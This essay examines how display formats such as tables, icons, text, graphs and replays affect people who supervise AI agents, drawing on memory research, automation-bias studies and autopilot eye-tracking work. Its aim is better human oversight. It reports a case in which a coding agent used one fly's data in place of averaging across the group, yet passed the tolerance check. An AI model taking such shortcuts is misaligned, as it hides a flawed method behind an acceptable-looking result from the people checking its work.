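# How display format affects people who supervise AI systems

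## What supervisors use displays for

The format of a display is the form in which it presents information, such as sentences, a table, icons, a graph, a diagram, a replay of screenshots or a sound. The same content, for example that an AI system has stopped and is waiting for permission to delete a file, can appear in any of these formats. People who supervise AI systems rarely see the system itself at work. They see a screen that somebody designed, and much of what they notice, overlook or remember depends on its format.

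A supervisor is a person responsible for watching, reviewing or approving what an AI system does, and for intervening. Increasingly, the system is an agent, which carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervening. They say that intervening requires both the understanding to see that something needs doing and the control to do it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems once those duties apply. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can leave a person responsible for preventing harm without any real means of doing so.

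Experiments on people supervising AI agents are recent and often small. There is far more research on pilots, control-room operators and clinicians working with older automation, and there are far more laboratory studies of memory. Those results are useful, but applying them to agents takes care because an agent can revise its plan halfway through a task.

### One person, six agents

Software developers already supervise several agents at once. *ParallelPilot* (2026) gives the example of a developer running three sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, side by side, one to build a feature, one to fix a bug and one to write tests. The 14 developers in its formative study, who all work this way regularly, already felt the load of coordinating and monitoring the sessions. Tools to help with this are also appearing. *Project Progress Desk* (2026) concerns a single view of all the projects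 a developer has running in Claude Code and in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent.

Suppose one person supervises six such agents, and four facts about each matter: its task, its current step, any permission it is waiting for, and its last error. Together these facts make up the agent's state, meaning what is true of it at a given moment.

| Agent | Task | Current step | Pending permission | Last error |
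|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fix the login bug | Running tests | None | None |
| B | Change the payment page | Editing code | None | A test timed out |
| C | Write tests for search | Waiting | Delete old test files | None |
| D | Move customer records | Copying records | None | None |
| E | Upgrade a code library | Waiting | Install a new package | Version conflict |
| F | Draft release notes | Reading past changes | None | None |

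The table contains 24 values, counting "none" as a value because it is useful for a supervisor to know that agent D has had no error. The table also goes out of date almost immediately. In ten minutes, agent C will either have moved on or still be waiting because nobody checked on it.

### Watching, approving and reviewing

A supervisor's needs from these values depend on the job. Someone watching live needs the current values and, above all, the changes in them, such as when D was copying records a moment ago and now has an error. The supervisor may have little time to act usefully, since an early mistake can affect everything the agent does next.

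Approving a single action is a narrower task. Agent C has stopped, and the supervisor must decide whether it may delete the old test files. The supervisor needs to know which files it would delete, what else depends on them, and whether anyone can restore them afterwards. Most of the other agents' 20 values are irrelevant to this decision.

Supervisors review work after the agent has finished. At this stage, "state" means the condition in which the agent left things. Supervisors usually also need to know how the agent got there, and for this they can use the action record, often called a trace, which stores the agent's steps, explanations and screenshots.

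*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) shows why the steps an agent takes matter as well as its answer. Passi and Singh did fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well coding agents perform ordinary analyses. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory's norm is to compute an average for each fly and then average across the group, but the agent used a single fly to represent them all. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's true average, so the answer fell within the tolerance and passed. Only checking the agent's procedure revealed the shortcut. The case shows that a correct result can hide a wrong method, though fieldwork in one laboratory cannot establish how often that happens.

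Reading every step an AI system took is often impractical. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, whose researchers asked it which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, and the raw log ran to 7,230 words. Checking finished work can also overwhelm a reviewer, even without a log. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists two exercises with 41 student answers each, all graded by an AI system. Participants had 20 minutes to check the grades, or under 15 seconds per answer. They often went through the tests one by one anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

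Other researchers divide supervision differently. Passi and Singh count approvals as part of live monitoring and add steering, by which they mean setting an agent's limits and instructions before it starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study with 17 experienced developers, found two kinds of early work, setting controls in advance and planning with the agent. Both matter for safety, but they raise fewer questions about how to show state because there is little state to show before the agent starts. Approval should be its own category because the agent is paused and the person has one decision to make, so the display has to support a different task from following six running agents.

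### The formats

All of the following can carry at least part of the six agents' state.

- Text puts the values into sentences. A raw log is text, and so is a three-line written summary.
- A table gives each agent a row and each kind of value a column.
- An icon is a small picture or mark with a fixed meaning, such as a red triangle beside agent B for "error".
- A graph plots quantities as positions or lengths, for instance the number of errors per hour.
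- A diagram uses place and connecting lines to show how things relate: agents B and E, say, joined to a file that both are changing.
- A replay runs through screenshots or recorded steps in the order in which they happened.
- Sound includes tones, alarms and speech, and it reaches someone who is looking elsewhere.

In *External Cognition*, Scaife and Rogers count diagrams, maps, plans, animations and virtual reality as graphical representations, and suggest that this variety is partly why researchers have struggled to explain how pictures help. A result about one kind of diagram may not hold for another, so a slogan like "visual beats verbal" is too coarse to guide a design.

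### Remembering, noticing, understanding, acting

A format can help a supervisor in one respect and hurt in another, so the respects need separate names.

Remembering can mean recall or recognition. In recall, the supervisor produces information that is no longer on the screen, such as "C was waiting to delete something." In recognition, the supervisor sees an item again and identifies it as familiar. Noticing means seeing that a value has changed or looks wrong. Understanding means working out what that implies, and acting means responding suitably in time, such as by pausing an agent or refusing a request.

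A flashing icon beside agent E may be excellent for noticing a problem but nearly useless for understanding it, since it doesn't show what went wrong. The full text of the version conflict may explain the problem well but do little to draw attention to it. Passi and Singh observe that a scrolling log of an agent's tool use is easy for builders to display but does little to help anyone spot the moment when the agent keeps a false piece of information. Helping supervisors notice problems also doesn't necessarily help them act. *ParallelPilot* presents a tool meant to make parallel work easier to coordinate and monitor, but states that this does not by itself make the agents' work easier to verify or intervene on.

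Even when supervisors use a display only to notice faults, a format that shows one fault well may not show another. The lead researcher in the biology laboratory checked analyses of how flies walk with a simple graph that had one line for the left front leg and one for the right. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so the lines should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they don't, the researcher can see at a glance that something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But an agent that carelessly passes data between the programming languages Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one, can shift every label by a single video frame. The graph would not reveal this error, because the lines would still alternate.

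Human-factors researchers, who study people working with machines, group several of these abilities under the term situation awareness, which means perceiving the current state, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. With agent E, for example, the supervisor perceives that it is waiting. She understands that the version conflict is the reason and that E proposed the new package to fix it. She anticipates that the upgrade may break the payment page that agent B is editing. A supervisor can perceive the current state without understanding it or anticipating what comes next, and a display that shows all 24 values guarantees only the opportunity to perceive it. Gaube and colleagues treat situation awareness as a condition for a safe handover, when a person must take control from a system that has failed or reached its limits. Measuring situation awareness requires its own methods.

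### Equal information, unequal effort

Two displays can contain the same information but differ in how easily people can draw inferences from it. *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) calls two displays informationally equivalent if a person could infer everything in each from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, anything a person can infer quickly and easily from one can be inferred just as quickly and easily from the other.

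How much a format helps depends on the question the reader is trying to answer. The table of six agents could be written as a paragraph containing the same 24 values. It would say that agent A is fixing the login bug, is running tests, needs no permission and has had no error, that agent B is changing the payment page, and so on to F. To find which agents are waiting for permission, a reader of the table scans one column of six cells, while a reader of the paragraph has to find the relevant clause for each agent. The table has a smaller advantage when the question is what agent D is doing, because the reader only needs to find D.

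Larkin and Simon divided the mental work into search, recognition and inference. They estimated search from a geometry proof, assuming that finding one element means checking 24 others on average, half of 48. A typical rule in the proof needs about ten elements. With the facts in a list, ten separate searches take roughly 240 checks. In a diagram the ten elements sit together at one or two places, so 24 to 48 checks are enough. Their example for recognition is a set of points, where a smooth curve or a sudden jump is obvious on a graph but hard to find in a table of coordinates. Inference, which means drawing the conclusion once the facts have been found, hardly differed between the two formats, and the proof took four geometric steps in both.

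These figures come from a model of problem solving, not from timing people at screens, so we can use them to explain why a format might help but not to predict how many seconds a supervisor would save. Larkin and Simon also included "sometimes" in their title because a diagram helps only if its maker has grouped the things people will use together and the reader knows how to read it. They illustrate the second condition with Serbian and Croatian, which are nearly the same when spoken but use different scripts, so readers of one struggle with newspapers in the other. Similarly, a new supervisor may get nothing from a diagram that an experienced colleague reads in a second.

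A comparison of display formats should hold the content constant. Supervisors in a test might find failed agents faster with a panel of icons than with a log. But if the panel has one red mark per failure and the log has thousands of words about everything else, the test has compared a short selection with a long record. The icons themselves may not have helped, since a two-line text listing the failed agents might have worked as well. A fair test would give both groups the same 24 values, updated at the same moments, and change only the format.

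Researchers sometimes cannot match the information in two display formats exactly. Six icons cannot convey the wording of a version conflict, for example, and designers often choose icons because they omit detail. The wording can be put behind a click, but a supervisor who never clicks won't see it. Researchers can still compare two complete designs, as long as they attribute the result to the whole design and not to its format alone. Advice to builders should be read with the same distinction in mind. Passi and Singh's recommendation to show selected cues instead of everything the agent did is mainly about content rather than format.

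### Leaning on the system

Displays also influence how carefully people check an AI system's work. Automation bias is the tendency to substitute an automated system's output for one's own attention and judgement. It leads to errors of omission, such as missing a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, such as following the system's wrong advice. Accepting a wrong output or action is called overreliance.

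*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found automation bias in novices and experts, and in both individuals and teams. Training and instructions did not prevent it. The review also found a related problem, complacency, in which people monitor automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention. Someone who answers email while six agents run is in that position. Since telling people to be careful does not solve the problem, much depends on how designers arrange the work and the display, though a better display may not be enough.

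Two recent papers extend the worry to agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how agents act faster than people can review, and how repeated requests for approval make people less careful until they approve by reflex. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that long use of AI systems gradually erodes the abilities people need to oversee them. It is a position paper that builds on earlier work about automation, so its claim about agents is more a reasoned warning than a measured result.

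To say whether a display makes checking better, researchers have to count two things. A hit is a fault that the supervisor correctly flags. A false alarm is a flag on something that is not a fault. The hit rate alone can mislead, because a supervisor who rejects every request catches every bad one. Suppose that with a text display people flag 80% of faulty actions and 10% of sound ones, and that with icons they flag 90% and 30%. The icons look better on hits. Signal detection theory, the standard psychological account of such yes-or-no judgements, separates the ability to tell faults from sound actions from the mere readiness to raise a flag. Its usual measure of ability is

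d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. For these invented figures d′ is about 2.1 with text and 1.8 with icons. The icons made people readier to object and somewhat worse at telling the difference.

The same two counts apply to an automatic detector that warns the supervisor. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that earlier studies often found a detector's false alarms more damaging to human performance and trust than its misses. However, most of those studies used difficult detection tasks, and one that used mistakes on easy tasks found that false alarms and misses affected trust similarly. The consequences of each error also depend on the job. On a railway, an unnecessary stop may cause only a delay, while failing to detect a person on the track can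 be fatal. Among the six agents, a needless pause delays agent F's release notes by a few minutes, whereas a missed fault in agent D could damage customer records.

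## Choosing a format for what supervisors must remember

Before choosing a format for an agent's state, a designer has to decide whether the supervisor needs to remember that state. Agent C's request to delete old test files, for example, can stay on the screen until somebody answers it, so nobody has to remember it. Psychologists call it cognitive offloading when people rely on a note, a calendar or a display instead of their memory.

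The evidence on what people remember once the screen is gone comes from laboratory memory experiments, many of them with students and none with people supervising AI agents. Any conclusion about supervising the six agents is therefore an inference, and some of these inferences go much further beyond the evidence than others.

### Remembering a state or keeping it on screen

For values that change, a display has an advantage that no choice of format can give to memory: software can update it. Suppose a supervisor memorises all 24 values of the six agents perfectly and then turns to other work, and suppose each update alters one of the 24 at random. A given value has a 23 in 24 chance of surviving one update, so its chance of surviving 16 of them is

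(23/24)^16 ≈ 0.51.

If updates were random, about half of what a supervisor remembers would be out of date after 16 updates, even if she had forgotten nothing. In practice, the tasks hardly ever change while the current steps change all the time, so her memory of the steps would go out of date sooner.

But people look away from screens, and screens have limited room. If a supervisor opens the full text of agent E's version conflict, it may cover the panel that shows the other five agents. If a permission request reaches her on her phone, she has to remember what she told the agent to do before she can judge whether the request makes sense. And if a colleague asks her in the corridor whether it is safe to restart the customer database, she can answer well only if she remembers that agent D is copying records.

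Relying on the screen probably also makes people worse at managing without it, because people memorize information in a way that suits how they expect to use it. In *Encoding Processes in Recognition and Recall*, Tversky (1973) gave people items made of pictures and words and told them to expect either a recognition test or a recall test. They did better on the test they expected. They had also learned the items differently. Linking the details within each item improved recognition, while linking the items to one another improved recall.

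A supervisor who expects the panel to be there whenever she looks is preparing for neither kind of test. Tversky's experiment did not include people who expected no test, so we can't use it to estimate how much she would lose when the panel freezes. It still seems sensible to decide which few facts she must know without the screen, and to tell her that she will have to recall them. Most lists would include which agent can alter customer records and how to stop it. Tversky's result on recall also suggests teaching these facts in relation to each other (for example, that agent E's upgrade could break the page agent B is editing) instead of drilling each agent's details separately.

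### Pictures against words

Other things being equal, people remember pictures better than words. This is called the picture superiority effect, and it is the best-known result about format and memory. The classic reference is a 1973 paper by the psychologists Paivio and Csapo. Coglode's *Picture Superiority Effect*, a popular summary, describes an experiment in which 142 people were in three groups. One group saw 72 pictures, another saw 72 nouns, and the third saw 72 abstract words. Each item appeared for a fraction of a second, followed by a five-second pause, and people then recalled as many items as they could.

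*Symbol superiority* (Roberts, MacLeod and Fernandes, 2023) reports an experiment in which 218 adults in Canada and the United States recalled 46% of the pictures they had studied and 41% of the words. Each person studied 20 line drawings of everyday objects, 20 names of such objects and 20 familiar graphic symbols, in separate blocks. After each block they judged the pitch of tones, to prevent rehearsal, and then had two minutes to type everything they remembered. The difference between pictures and words is statistically solid, but it amounts to one extra item in 20, which is less than Coglode's headline claim that people remember images "far better than words" suggests.

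Researchers disagree about why pictures have this advantage, and the answer matters for anyone drawing icons. Under Paivio's dual coding theory, someone who sees a drawing of an apple usually stores both an image and the word "apple", whereas someone who reads "apple" often stores only the word. A person who has stored both can recall the item through either one. The theory also explains why people remember "apple" better than "peace", since an apple is easier to imagine. A picture of a white dove should make "peace" easier to remember in much the same way.

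The rival explanation for why people remember drawings better than words is that drawings are more distinctive. English words reuse the same 26 letters, while drawings differ in shape, line and symmetry, so they are harder to confuse with one another. Some researchers attribute the distinctiveness to meaning instead of appearance. The word "play" on a video player is close in meaning to "start" and "begin", and it also refers to games and theatre. Hardly any other symbols are close in meaning to the triangle on the play button.

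An icon should help mainly when the supervisor can name it if dual coding is right, or when it looks unlike the other icons if physical distinctiveness is right. Some older experiments count against the simplest form of dual coding, because pictures had their usual advantage even though people did not seem to be naming them. *Listening to the Picture-Superiority Effect* (2019) tried to separate the explanations with an auditory version of the effect. This version occurs in free recall, where people produce whatever they can remember in any order, but the experiments could not extend it to recognition. Both mechanisms may contribute, and the kind of test may determine which one matters more. A designer can satisfy both theories by choosing icons that people can name at once and that look nothing like each other.

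### Symbols and status icons

Most status icons have meaning only by convention, as a red triangle does when it means "error", whereas the pictures in these experiments look like what they represent, as a drawing of an apple does. The closest laboratory research is the work by Roberts and colleagues on common graphic symbols, such as the dollar sign and the peace sign.

In the first experiment, 128 students saw 25 symbols in one block and 25 words in another, for two seconds each. They then drew the symbols or wrote the words they remembered. On average, they recalled about 11 symbols (44%) and 8 words (32%). Because of a programming error, some items always appeared as symbols and the others always as words, so the choice of items could explain some of the difference. Drawing the answers might also have helped memory by itself.

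The second experiment removed both problems and is the most useful of the set for a display designer. It tested recognition in 273 students, split into four groups. Each student studied 40 items, as symbols or as words, and then saw 80 items and said whether each was old or new. For two of the groups, the format changed between study and test, so someone who had studied the dollar sign saw the word "dollar". A hit is an old item called old, and a false alarm is a new item called old. The scores in the last column are hits minus false alarms, calculated before rounding.

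| Format at study | Format at test | Hits | False alarms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | Symbols | 84% | 18% | 0.66 |
| Words | Words | 72% | 17% | 0.56 |
| Symbols | Words | 64% | 28% | 0.36 |
| Words | Symbols | 47% | 23% | 0.24 |

When the format stayed the same between study and test, people who used symbols scored 0.10 higher than people who used words. Changing the format in either direction lowered scores by about 0.30, three times that difference. On average, people tested with symbols did about as well as people tested with words. Studying symbols helped, and so did being tested in the format they had studied.

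Supervisors constantly switch between formats. One of them might see a red triangle beside agent B in the morning and read "payment test timed out" in an email at lunch. She is then in the position of the third group, and may not connect the two or may think the email describes a new fault. The easiest remedy is to use the same icon and the same few words in the panel, the phone notification, the email and the handover note. Roberts and colleagues did not test an icon with its label beside it, so I am inferring from their results that the pair would avoid most of the problems caused by switching formats.

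The third experiment tested whether symbols might be easier to remember only because people know far fewer symbols than words, and so have fewer candidates to search through. Roberts and colleagues compared 80 symbols with the names of 80 kitchen vegetables, a similarly small set. The 189 students still remembered symbols better, with a score of 0.68 against 0.59 for vegetables. Hit rates were almost equal (82% for symbols and 83% for vegetables), and the whole advantage came from fewer false alarms (14% against 24%). Vegetables are more alike in meaning than a dollar sign and a play button are, which may account for some of those false memories. False alarms still matter for supervisors, who can go wrong by "remembering" an error that an agent never had.

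The advantage of symbols over words was half as large in the experiment with drawings as in the first experiment. People recalled 47% of the symbols and 41% of the words. This time they typed their answers, and the words named concrete objects. Both were changes from the first experiment, and the results can't separate their effects.

Letter codes may not improve memory at all. *Symbolism itself does not improve memory for elements on the periodic table* (2025) compared chemical symbols such as H with the full names of the elements and with meaningless letters, and found that standing for something was not enough to improve memory. This fits the view that symbols owe much of their memory advantage to their visual form, and it is a reason to expect little memory benefit from marking pending permissions with a "P" and errors with an "E".

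The evidence is mixed on whether people remember familiar symbols better. Dual coding predicts that people should remember a symbol better if they know what it means. Roberts and colleagues had 337 students rate 80 symbols for familiarity, then compared the ratings with how well 579 people in the earlier experiments had remembered each one. The correlation was only 0.03, but the average familiarity rating was 5.7 out of 7, so the set contained few really obscure symbols. A neural network's estimates of how memorable each symbol is did somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.23. In the second experiment, students who were better at matching symbols to their meanings also remembered the symbols better. In *Memory for Symbolic Images* (Roberts, Fernandes and MacLeod, 2023), which used the logos of professional sports teams, familiarity did influence the advantage of pictures over names.

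This has limited practical importance for a supervisor, because an icon she remembers but can't interpret is no use to her. A larger problem is that all these experiments tested whether people remembered seeing an item. Each symbol appeared once, and nobody had to remember what it was attached to. A status panel repeats a few icons across six agents. It is easy to remember that a "waiting" icon appeared somewhere, but the supervisor needs to remember that it belonged to agents C and E. The symbol experiments provide little evidence about memory for such pairings, so they support using a distinctive icon for each agent's task more than using a shared set of icons for status.

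### Graphs and tables from memory

Pairings matter in data displays too. Someone who has seen a chart of errors per hour may remember the chart vividly but not know which agent the steep line belonged to. Researchers who study recall from graphs and tables therefore ask participants about the content.

*An experimental evaluation of the impact of data display format on recall* reports two experiments, the second of which confirmed the first. A graph improved recall when the task was spatial, but the format made no difference to the recall of specific facts. Among the six agents, a graph might help a supervisor remember that agent B's errors rose through the morning while the others stayed flat. It would probably not help her remember that B had seven errors at ten o'clock. Treating a trend as spatial goes beyond the result, but it is a natural step because a reader sees a trend as a slope.

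However, graphs do not always improve recall. Watson and Driver (1983) found that people recalled no more from three-dimensional plots than from tables. In three experiments that compared bar graphs, line graphs and tables, people who answered from memory made the fewest errors with bar graphs. When they could look at the data while answering, they made slightly fewer errors with tables, but the differences between formats could have been due to chance. This suggests that the format of such data matters more when people must remember the data than when they can still see them.

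The oldest and largest body of evidence comes from Washburne, who in 1927 tested how accurately people recalled quantities from tables and graphs. He concluded that bar graphs suited complex comparisons, pictographs (rows of little pictures) suited simple ones, line graphs suited trends, and tables suited specific values. Later writers on display design repeated this advice. Meyer reanalysed the results in *A new look at an old study on information display* and found support only for the claim about tables and specific values, though the other claims may still be true.

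For exact values, Meyer's reanalysis favours tables, while the two experiments on display format found no difference. Neither result favours graphs, so a table is the safer choice when the supervisor must remember a particular number. For patterns, the case for graphs is moderate. The bar graph results point the same way, but the studies asked different questions, which could easily change which format does better.

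A map-like display, which shows groups as regions, may help supervisors remember connections, such as which agents are changing the same file. In one comparison, people recalled the data better from map-like displays than from diagrams of dots and lines, the obvious format for linking agents to files. Agents B and E could sit inside one shaded area labeled with the shared file's name. Applying this result to a picture of six agents is a small extrapolation, and with so few agents the difference may not matter.

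Most of the six agents' state, such as "waiting to install a new package," is not quantitative, so graphing it would add no information.

### Values that keep changing

In the experiments so far, people studied a fixed set of items and were then tested. A supervisor has to remember values that change, and each new value replaces one she had also learned. The old value can then come to mind as readily as the new one, just as someone who uses the same large car park every day may recall yesterday's space as readily as today's. Psychologists call this proactive interference.

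Yntema and Mueser introduced the standard laboratory task for studying how well people remember changing information in 1960. A person receives a stream of updates, each giving a new value for some object, and from time to time must give a particular object's current value. According to Schoppek's *Memory for Continually Changing Information* (2000), their main comparison was between people who tracked many different attributes of one object and people who tracked the same attribute of many objects. The second group did worse, apparently because values of the same kind interfered with one another.

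This comparison changed both the number of objects and the similarity of the values. Venturino separated the two in a 1997 study in which 100 people tracked attributes of fire engines, such as their location and the number of firefighters aboard. Each person had to keep track of two, four or six values. An update arrived every seven seconds, and after roughly every five to seven updates, people had to answer a question about a current value. Some groups tracked values of a single kind, such as six numbers of firefighters, while others tracked values that were each of a different kind.

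Performance suffered when the values were of the same kind. This accounted for 15% of the variation in performance, while the number of fire engines accounted for only 1%. Adding more values also hurt performance much more when they were all of one kind, and the decline was steepest when those values belonged to different engines. Someone watching six agents that each have a "current step" and a "last error" is in a similar situation.

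The typical error, which made up 44% of the total, was to give a previous value instead of the current one. Suppose the tanker has four firefighters, the ladder engine then gets seven, the tanker changes to five, and the pumper gets four. Someone making this error would say the tanker has four, when it now has five. People made these errors faster than other errors, in 4.6 seconds on average compared with 5.3. A supervisor who says "C is still running tests" without hesitation may be giving the answer that was right ten minutes ago, so her speed is a poor guide to whether she is correct.

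Schoppek built a mathematical model to see whether ordinary assumptions about memory could explain these results. It has three parts. If a person is tracking n values and each update changes one of them at random, then the chance that a value is still current after k further updates is

(1 − 1/n)^k.

With six values and five further updates, this is about 40%. The model next estimates whether the person can retrieve the memory of an update at all. Where r is the number of times she rehearsed it and L is the number of seconds since it arrived,

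odds of retrieval = 2r / √L.

The model fit the data best with 12 rehearsals, which gives a retrieval chance of about 90% after seven seconds and 74% after seventy. When the values are all of one kind, the model allows for interference by multiplying this chance by (1/n + 0.5), where n is the number of values. The multiplier is 1 for two values, 0.75 for four and 0.67 for six, so interference lowers the chance only when there are more than two values.

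The model predicts how often people answer correctly by multiplying the chance that each update is still current by the chance of retrieving it, summing over all updates, and dividing by n. The predictions matched Venturino's 12 conditions fairly well, accounting for 89% of the variation between them. A version with interference but no fading over time still accounted for 77%. Interference therefore seems to cause most of the errors, and showing a supervisor fresher information would not fix it. But Schoppek chose the model's two adjustable numbers to fit these same results, and considered 12 rehearsals probably too many, so the percentages are not forecasts for people watching agents.

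In the model, rehearsing only the newest value helps, because rehearsing older values strengthens the memories that compete with it. That would be a reason to keep older values out of the main panel, although a supervisor also needs the old value to see that something has changed.

Long before this model, Yntema drew practical rules from a series of experiments on short-term memory. Each variable an operator tracks should have its own set of possible states, which no other variable shares. A few variables with many possible states are better than many variables with few. A variable should not change state more often than necessary. Yntema also found that orderly relations between the current states of different variables could help a great deal, at least in the extreme cases tested, but regularity in the sequence of one variable's states did not help much.

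The table of six agents breaks the first two rules. "Waiting" appears as the current step of both C and E, and "none" appears eight times in the last two columns. A supervisor who recalls "waiting" or "none" can't tell from the word which agent it describes.

### Fixed positions

A display can also make similar values easier to tell apart by giving each one its own place. Schoppek reports that in Hess, Detweiler and Ellis (1999), people did better on the keeping-track task when the values of different attributes appeared in separate locations than when they appeared in the same one. If each agent's request has its own row, a supervisor might remember agent C's request partly as "the one in the third row".

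As with symbols and words, the layout helps people only if it is still there when they need to remember. In a related two-session experiment, people used the layout when it was present both while they learned the values and while they answered. Those who had trained with it did poorly when it was missing when they had to answer.

This conflicts with the common practice of sorting urgent items to the top of a work list. Sorting makes agent C's request easier to find, but it moves all the other agents, so the supervisor can no longer rely on having learned where they are. Six agents all fit on the screen, so software can mark C's row in place without sorting the list. With 60 agents, the supervisor can't learn every position anyway, and a sorted list probably makes more sense. Testing is needed to find the number of agents at which sorting becomes the better choice.

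A phone notification has no rows, so it loses the cue that a row's position provides. It can restore some of that cue by naming the position as well as the agent, or by including a small picture of the panel with the agent's row highlighted. None of these experiments used such a picture, and it would be worth the space only if it were legible on a phone.

### The six agents again

Of the 24 values, the six tasks are the best candidates for memorizing because they stay the same while the agents work on them. The other 18 change, and a supervisor is unlikely to remember them all, since people in the keeping-track experiments struggled with six.

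| Values | What to ask of memory | Format | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six tasks | Learn them | Short name and a distinctive icon, in a fixed row | Symbol and position experiments; nobody tested icons for agents |
| Six current steps | Nothing | Specific words in a fixed place | Keeping-track experiments; the step to agents is an inference |
| Six pending permissions | Nothing until answered | Full wording, visible until the supervisor decides | Inference from the frequency of previous-state errors |
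| Six last errors | At most that one occurred | Icon with the same few words wherever the error appears | Inference from the cost of changing formats |

When some of the changing values must be moved off the screen, for example into a handover note, Yntema's rules suggest combining each agent's current step, permission and error into one status. Each status should use words that apply to no other agent.

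| Row | Agent and task | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, login bug | Running login tests |
| 2 | B, payment page | Editing payment code after a payment test timed out |
| 3 | C, search tests | Waiting to delete old test files |
| 4 | D, customer records | Copying customer records |
| 5 | E, library upgrade | Waiting to install a package because of a version conflict |
| 6 | F, release notes | Reading past changes |

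This version has six changing values instead of 18, and each identifies its agent. It leaves out "none", so readers have to know that if a status doesn't mention an error, there wasn't one. If the software might have failed to report an error, the note should include that. The wording should also change only when something important has happened. A status that switches between "running login tests" and "reading test output" every few seconds breaks Yntema's third rule and gives the supervisor very little information.

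The rewritten table is harder to search, because someone looking for pending permissions has to read six statuses instead of scanning one column. The original columns are therefore better for the panel that stays in view, where searching matters more than remembering. The merged status suits the notification and the handover note. Both formats should use the same row order, the same icons and as many of the same words as possible, to make switching between them easier. For example, "delete old test files" in the panel should not become "cleanup approval" on the phone.

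## Making changes noticeable

If the agents' changing values stay on the screen, the supervisor doesn't have to remember them, but she still has to notice when one changes. A new value can be on the screen for minutes before anyone notices it. The evidence on why this happens and what helps comes mostly from pilots in flight simulators and from people watching simulated robots, drones and aircraft, and none of it comes from people supervising software agents.

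### Why people miss visible changes

A change usually attracts attention because something flickers or moves where it happens. If the supervisor blinks, shifts her gaze or switches windows at that moment, she misses the flicker and can discover the change only by comparing the new value with her memory of the old one. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a change "change blindness", and it can happen even when the change is large. People also overestimate how well they notice changes, so a supervisor who feels sure she would see agent C stop may well be wrong. In one applied monitoring experiment, participants were too confident that they would spot changes unaided, and they underestimated how much an automatic change detector would help.

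People can also look straight at something without registering it, which is called inattentional blindness. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, cite a 1999 experiment in which almost half of the viewers following one part of the action in a video failed to notice something unexpected in the same place, such as a "gorilla" walking through. Expectations can have a similar effect at work. Before Spanair flight 5022 crashed, a visual check of the wing flaps did not reveal that they were set wrong for take-off.

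Even an attentive supervisor can read small text only near the point she is looking at, so she has to check the values one by one. If each of the 24 values takes her half a second, checking them all takes 12 seconds. If she spends a tenth of her time on the panel, she sees each value about once every two minutes. Movement at the edge of her vision can draw her attention sooner, just as a pilot may notice the speed scale sliding, but a word changing from "running" to "waiting" produces very little movement.

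Each signal added to a display makes the others less noticeable, but removing information means the supervisor has to look for it. Yang and Liu (2025), in *The Impact of Information Presentation Modes on Visual Search*, found a possible case of too much information when they asked people to shut down overheating equipment quickly. Everyone answered correctly, but the average time was 2.3 seconds with text, 2.6 with pictures and 3.1 with both. On slower routine tasks, the combination was fastest. Only four people used each format, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Pairing an icon with words probably helps memory, but it is worth testing before anyone uses it for an alert that needs an answer within seconds.

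Attention also declines over a long watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. According to the research Mumaw and Billman summarise, sustained monitoring is stressful hard work, and performance can drop within 15 minutes. People cope by taking mental breaks, so a pilot whose eyes are on the instruments may be thinking about a holiday. Pilots seem able to suppress this mind-wandering when they expect a short, important period of monitoring. A supervisor watching six agents all afternoon has no such period unless somebody creates one. For example, agent D could pause before it starts writing to the customer database and ask the supervisor to watch the next two minutes.

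### Autopilot modes

Airliners are the best-studied case of people missing changes in an automated system's state. An autopilot works in modes, such as holding an altitude or following a planned descent, and a modern one typically has more than 20. Short text labels at the top of the primary flight display, the main screen in front of each pilot, show which modes are active. The autopilot can change mode without a command from the pilot, and the change may not affect the flight until much later. The labels are therefore much like the "current step" column for the six agents.

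The most detailed evidence comes from an eye-tracking study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007). *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes the study. Ten captains and ten first officers each flew a one-hour flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, with an experimenter acting as the second pilot. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) lists the events that the researchers built into the flight, including a change of runway, a new cruising altitude and three false mode labels.

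The pilots looked at the mode labels 2.5% of the time, or about 90 seconds in an hour. The average glance lasted 0.4 seconds, so they would have glanced at the labels about 225 times an hour, or once every 16 seconds. That might be enough if the glances came at the right moments, but the pilots frequently failed to verify modes they had selected themselves and often missed changes that the autopilot made automatically.

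Other studies give different percentages. In an Airbus A340 simulator, pilots from four crews looked at the labels 4.7% of the time. In a NASA simulator study of approaches to landing, at least one of the two pilots was looking at them for about 12% of the flight. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the approach is a busy phase and the NASA figure combines two people. For designers, what pilots do after a mode change is more useful to know than an average over the whole flight. In one study that Sarter reviews, pilots never looked at the labels after 40% of mode changes. When they did look, it was usually within 10 seconds, and if they had not looked within 20, they tended to miss the change altogether.

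Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker (2006) also tracked pilots' eyes, and found that crews relied little on the labels and used a variety of other strategies to keep track of the autopilot's status. Sarter's review likewise found that pilots prefer to watch the aircraft's behavior, such as its speed and altitude. This is sensible most of the time, but it fails when the autopilot has entered a mode that will affect the aircraft only later.

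### Looking at a label without understanding it

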